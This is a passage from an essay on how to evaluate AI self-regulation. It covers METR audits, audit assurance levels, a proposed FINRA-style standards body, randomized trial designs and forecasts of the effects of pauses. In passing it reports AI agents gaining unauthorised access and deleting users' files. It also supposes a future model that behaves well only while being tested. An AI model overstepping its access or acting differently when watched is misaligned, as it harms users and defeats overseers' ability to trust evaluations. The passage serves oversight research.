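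METR's main finding in November was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. Outsiders cannot check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts.

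Small choices in the analysis can change the estimate a lot. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined set of benchmarks grew at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. With the underlying data, other researchers could test more of these choices and apply the same method to OpenAI or Google, rather than having to trust METR's judgement.

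Anthropic also controlled what METR could examine. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, based on how much auditors must take on trust. It places the best practice as of January 2026 at the first level. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

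METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closer to a common measure. It assesses the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, and it covers the same month for all four companies. If METR repeated the assessment every year with the same questions, researchers could begin to compare how the risk changed at each company.

### Specifying a usable measure

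A measure based on unauthorised access could look like this:

| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | An agent uses a file, credential or system that its operator has not authorised, whether or not anybody is hurt |
| Exposure | Tasks and agent-hours in which the agent could have reached such a file, credential or system |
| Fixed protocol | The same test scenarios, and the same search of records from real use, at every company |
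| Independent collection | Evaluators whom the company neither chooses nor pays select the records and publish the counts |
| Evidence that it predicts harm | Models that do better on the measure cause fewer damaging break-ins when people use them |

AI agents produce data much faster than chemical plants. If agents gained unauthorised access 10 times per million hours, researchers could detect a fall to 5 with about 4.7 million hours in each group. They would need more hours if several incidents had the same cause, as Anthropic's four cases did.

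The protocol can't stay completely fixed, because developers will eventually train on any scenario that becomes public. Evaluators could keep the scenarios secret, replace half of them each year, and run last year's model on the new half. If it scored 10% on the old scenarios and 15% on the new ones, the new ones are harder, and a rise from 10% to 15% between years would not show that models had become worse. This takes time, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers say they now get far less of it before a release. Results also go out of date when a company changes its model, so Brundage and colleagues recommend publishing the conditions under which a finding stops being valid.

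Anthropic already accepts part of the case for independence. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but Anthropic still chooses its own evaluators. Random assignment, as in Duflo and colleagues' trial in Gujarat, would remove that choice, and a rule against redacting the basic counts would let outsiders use the results. Companies could still keep their algorithms secret, since counts of incidents and hours reveal very little about how to build a model.

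The last requirement is the hardest to meet. As with any proxy, researchers would have to show that harm tends to fall when the measure improves. If the correlation were 0.5, researchers would need about 29 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting it. There are plenty of models, but successive models from one company share data, methods and staff, so they are not independent. Researchers could begin with common harms, such as agents deleting users' files, which would provide enough cases to test the measure's predictions. A measure that passed that test might still fail to predict a catastrophe.

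## What evaluation could show whether AI self-regulation works?

Evaluators also need a programme to evaluate, and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a plausible one in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants the United States to create a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under a federal regulator's supervision. AI companies would probably provide most of its funding. The body would test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

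The plan depends on an evaluation, but Hassabis doesn't specify what would count as effective. The tests might identify dangerous models reliably without reducing harm, for instance if companies released the models anyway. Showing that the body makes people safer is much harder than showing that its tests find dangers.

Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The Trump administration drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for leading developers, but the order has stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

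So far, AI self-regulation consists only of promises. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord agreeing to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord carries no penalties (PYMNTS, *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth*, 2026), though the White House is considering making it binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

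### Should the government do it instead?

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all want outsiders to test models before public release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That leaves open who should write the tests and who should run them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes that government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model. The government could also stop a company from releasing a dangerous model or using it internally. Unlike a voluntary body, a law would cover companies that refuse to join and those that would leave once the rules became expensive. Amodei would let states pass stricter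 laws and would keep companies liable for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) supports both positions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare an industry-funded body with the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA gives public representatives a majority on its board, but those representatives can acquire conflicts of interest too. Nguyen and colleagues would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for deciding what "safe" means. They also don't want the government to write the tests, and would prefer that independent institutions evaluate the models.

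The case against relying on government is mainly about competence. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone have the expertise and agility to keep standards high, and Hassabis expects his testing body to revise its tests about every three months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, accepts that a government would make contested judgements about which models to block, but still prefers that to trusting companies to weigh their own profits against public safety.

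Either kind of regulator might approve dangerous models. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors under pressure to let progress continue may then approve models without convincing evidence that they are safe.

The dispute is about whether a government regulator would do better than Hassabis's body. An evaluation of the body could not settle this, because it would only estimate how much safer companies are with the body than without it. Comparing America with Europe would not help much, because companies sell largely the same models in both places.

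### Why a simple comparison would fail

If the leading developers all joined on the same day, as six companies did with the accord, evaluators would have no comparison group. INPO's evaluators face the same problem. Hassabis expects membership of the frontier group to carry prestige, which would make staying out less attractive.

A company that did stay out would probably be a poor comparison. Google puts AI into search, email and phones, while Anthropic mostly sells access to its models, so their incident rates would differ even if they were equally careful. Models also change within months, so a two-year study would follow several generations of models with different abilities. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

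If incidents fell during 2027, a before-and-after comparison could not show whether the standards body or a change in law or politics was responsible. The European Commission gained powers in August 2026 to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Under a federal framework, the US government asks companies to show it powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Democrats also take control of Congress in January 2027.

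Political attention may also reduce the data that evaluators need. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more congressional investigations and advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. Companies that follow this advice may promise and disclose less.

Companies also copy one another. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then take more interest in the practices. Such copying would hide part of a standards body's effect.

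### What six firms can prove

Suppose six developers agree to join, and a lottery chooses three to start now while the other three wait a year. The number of possible groups of three is

6! / (3! × 3!) = 20.

If the programme has no effect, each of the six companies would have the same results whichever group the lottery picked to start first. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference between starters and waiters for all 20 possible groups and see how unusual the actual difference is.

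In an invented example, three companies start the programme first and three wait. Rates of unauthorised access change by −6, −5 and −4 incidents per million hours of work by AI agents at the companies that start first, and by −3, −1 and +1 at those that wait. There are 20 ways to choose three starters from the six companies, and only this one gives a difference this favourable, because the three starters improved most. The one-sided p-value, the chance of a result at least this favourable if the programme has no effect, is therefore 1/20 = 0.05.

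No result can give a lower p-value than that. If the third starter had cut its rate by 2 instead of 4, a second group would have looked at least as good, and the p-value would be 0.10. A two-sided test, which also allows for harm, cannot give a p-value below 0.10. Researchers who want to use the one-sided test must say so before they see the data.

A useful programme would often fail to produce the perfect result. The table gives the programme's effect in standard deviations of companies' results, which are assumed to follow a bell curve.

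| True effect of the programme | Chance that all three starters beat all three waiters |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 13% |
| 1 standard deviation | 26% |
| 2 standard deviations | 62% |
| 2.5 standard deviations | 78% |

In the trials in Gujarat and Bangladesh, the effects on pollution and factory safety were about 0.2 standard deviations. The trials measured different outcomes, so the comparison is loose, but a trial with three companies in each group would almost certainly miss an effect of that size.

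Letting companies in more gradually gives the lottery more possible outcomes:

| How the six companies start | Possible lotteries | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Three now, three later | 20 | 0.05 |
| Two at a time | 90 | 0.011 |
| One at a time | 720 | 0.0014 |

Six companies could join one at a time, four months apart, within two years, with the last starting after 20 months. But there would still be only six companies. Having more possible lottery results makes a very small p-value possible, but the chance of getting one depends on how large and how quick the effect is. Companies that joined late would also have little time to show any benefit.

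### A design that could work

A better study would randomize individual model releases as well as companies. Suppose each of the six companies makes four major releases a year, or 48 in total over two years. The standards body runs its ordinary tests on all of them and, before release, does a deeper audit of half of each company's models, chosen by lottery. Skilled auditors are scarce, so the body probably could not audit every release in depth anyway.

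Evaluators would then run the same secret tests on the public version of every model. With 24 releases in each group, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations. This estimate assumes that the releases are independent. Successive models from one company are not independent, but comparing releases within a company reduces the problem.

The comparison would show whether a deep audit improves the model that receives it. It would miss any lessons the company applies to all its later models, since those would help both groups. It would also miss the effect of belonging to the body, so companies should join in random order too.

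The baseline could be unusually good, because evaluators can still test old models that developers have kept, whereas nobody can now measure what a chemical plant emitted in 1988. Evaluators could run the new protocol on every major model from the two years before the self-regulatory body began, to find out whether companies were already improving. Old incident records would be harder to use, because nobody can recover events that a company never logged.

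This is the whole design, with the problem that each part addresses:

| Part | Problem it reduces | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline from before the launch | Earlier trends and lasting differences between companies | Retired models and old incident records |
| Common test protocol | Every company using its own tests | Each model before release, with and without its safeguards |
| Random order of entry | Self-selection, and laws that reach every company at once | Companies' agreement to start on a date drawn by lot |
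| Random deep audits within companies | Too few companies to compare | Every major release, plus internal records for the audited half |
| Outcomes that outsiders collect | Companies choosing what to count | Records of incidents and hours of use, including use inside the company |
| Analysis plan published in advance | Researchers choosing the most flattering result | None |

Admitting companies to the standards body by lottery helps separate the body's effect from the effect of new laws. If the EU starts to enforce a rule in March, companies inside and outside the body all have to follow it. A law would still distort the result if it made the body unnecessary, for example by requiring the same tests of everyone. The estimate would then measure what the body adds to the law.

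Without a published plan, researchers could measure ten outcomes and report only the best. If the programme did nothing and the outcomes were independent, they would have a 40% chance of finding at least one result significant at the 5% level. In the plan, researchers should name one main outcome and the date counting starts. They should also state how they will treat a company that releases nothing for a year, and they should count any company that drops out as part of its original group.

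The body Hassabis proposes would review only models that score above a threshold on its benchmarks, so researchers could also compare models just above the threshold with models just below it. I would not expect much from this comparison, because few models would score close to the threshold and a company could deliberately lower a model's score to stay below it.

### How much access would the evaluators need?

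Most outside assessments of AI companies now rely on public information and on products that anyone can use, according to Brundage and colleagues. When companies do give more access, they usually set the terms in private contracts and can influence what the assessors publish. The paper's four assurance levels describe how much confidence an audit can support:

| Level | What the auditors can do | Status |
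|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess a particular system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | Best current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier developers |
| 2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Take still less on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

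The first level is enough for running a common test on a model before release, but evaluators need the second level to count incidents inside the company, where developers may use a model for months before the public sees it. Brundage and colleagues list the kinds of access an audit may require, including training processes, records of how the company divides its computing power, and interviews with staff.

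Even an evaluation at the second level would not detect a company that set out to deceive its auditors. A study at this level could conclude that recorded incidents fell, assuming that companies hid none. Planting fake incidents in the records would help evaluators find careless monitoring, but a determined company could keep a second set of records hidden from the evaluators.

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Some of its findings would also be national secrets. They propose publishing ratings, sharing findings confidentially with the company and classifying details of dangerous abilities. An evaluation of the body could rely on the least sensitive information, because it needs counts of incidents and test results rather than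 instructions for an attack. Evaluators might inspect the most sensitive records on company premises, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

The agreement should also make access hard to withdraw. Nguyen and colleagues would put several years of funding and model access into the same contract, so a company could not quietly end either one after a bad result. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. They would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

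### Estimating a delay that nobody can observe

Some voluntary measures have no comparison group. For example, Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Nobody can observe what would have happened if pretraining had started on time.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated the effect with a model. It simulates the arrival of dangerous capabilities twice:

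effect of the pause = simulated date with the pause − simulated date without it.

Lifland reports that a 42-day delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay's length. He and his colleagues think this estimate is slightly too low.

The main assumption is that Anthropic's research continues during the pause. If researchers keep finding better training methods, the run that starts in January will be more efficient than the one that would have started in November. Improvements that recovered 39 or 40 of the 42 lost days would leave a delay of two or three days. The estimated delay would be longer if the pause also slowed the research. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley notes that Anthropic is also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which a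 model of the pretraining delay alone would leave out.

Forecasters have used the same approach for Amodei's proposed "waiting period", during which a company may not use a new model to speed up its own AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, and Amodei suggests a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days. The estimates in the second and third columns are Lifland's medians, and those in the last column come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

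| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

Here the delay can be longer than the wait itself, because the rule applies again to each new model and slower research at one stage postpones the next. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is limited because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous.

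The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but their agreement is weak support for either because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model. If that model is wrong about how much AI speeds up research, both sets will be wrong. Lifland stresses that his medians come from wide distributions. Those distributions reflect uncertainty about the model's inputs and are not confidence intervals from repeated observations.

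Forecasters could test part of the model by publishing predictions of next year's benchmark scores and checking them. Accurate predictions would make the date with the pause more believable, since the pause happened, but the date without it would still be a simulation.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, because six weeks may erase much of Anthropic's lead over a competitor while barely changing when dangerous capabilities arrive.

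Amodei says that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its next model. Postponing those capabilities was not the main purpose of the pause. Evaluators could measure some of the improvement directly. For example, outside experts could try to steal a dummy file, protected in the same way as the weights, before the pause and again after it. This would measure progress toward one of the pause's goals, but not how much security would have improved without a pause.

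### What two years of data could answer

Two years would be long enough to find out whether companies submit their models on time and keep their promises, and whether the standards body's tests work. To check the tests, researchers could train a dangerous behaviour into each of 20 models, give the models to the standards body, and count how many of the behaviours it finds. If it found 18, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be about 68% to 99%. This is the most direct way to check Hassabis's condition that the tests be effective, though planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones.

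Evaluators could use the lottery of deep audits to test whether an audit leads to a large improvement in the released model. They could also assign some auditors at random, let companies choose others, and compare how many problems each group reports on the same models. The effect of joining the body would be harder to establish. With six companies, the study would probably detect it only if it were very large, so a null result would be weak evidence that joining has no effect.

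A two-year evaluation would show almost nothing about whether a standards body makes AI catastrophes less likely. Suppose that without the body the AI industry has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that the body halves it. The chance of two years without a catastrophe would be about 98% without the body and 99% with it.

Detecting this halving would take about 4,700 years of industry-wide activity with the body and another 4,700 without it, using the same formula that gave the number of plant-years for chemical accidents. Adding companies would reduce the time needed only if their risks were independent, but one dangerous model could affect everyone.

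Researchers could use break-ins by AI agents as a proxy, but they would have to extrapolate from the models they studied to more capable ones. A future model might stop breaking into systems during tests because it had become safer, or because it had learned to hold off while being tested. Two years of falling break-in rates among today's models would not show which explanation was correct.
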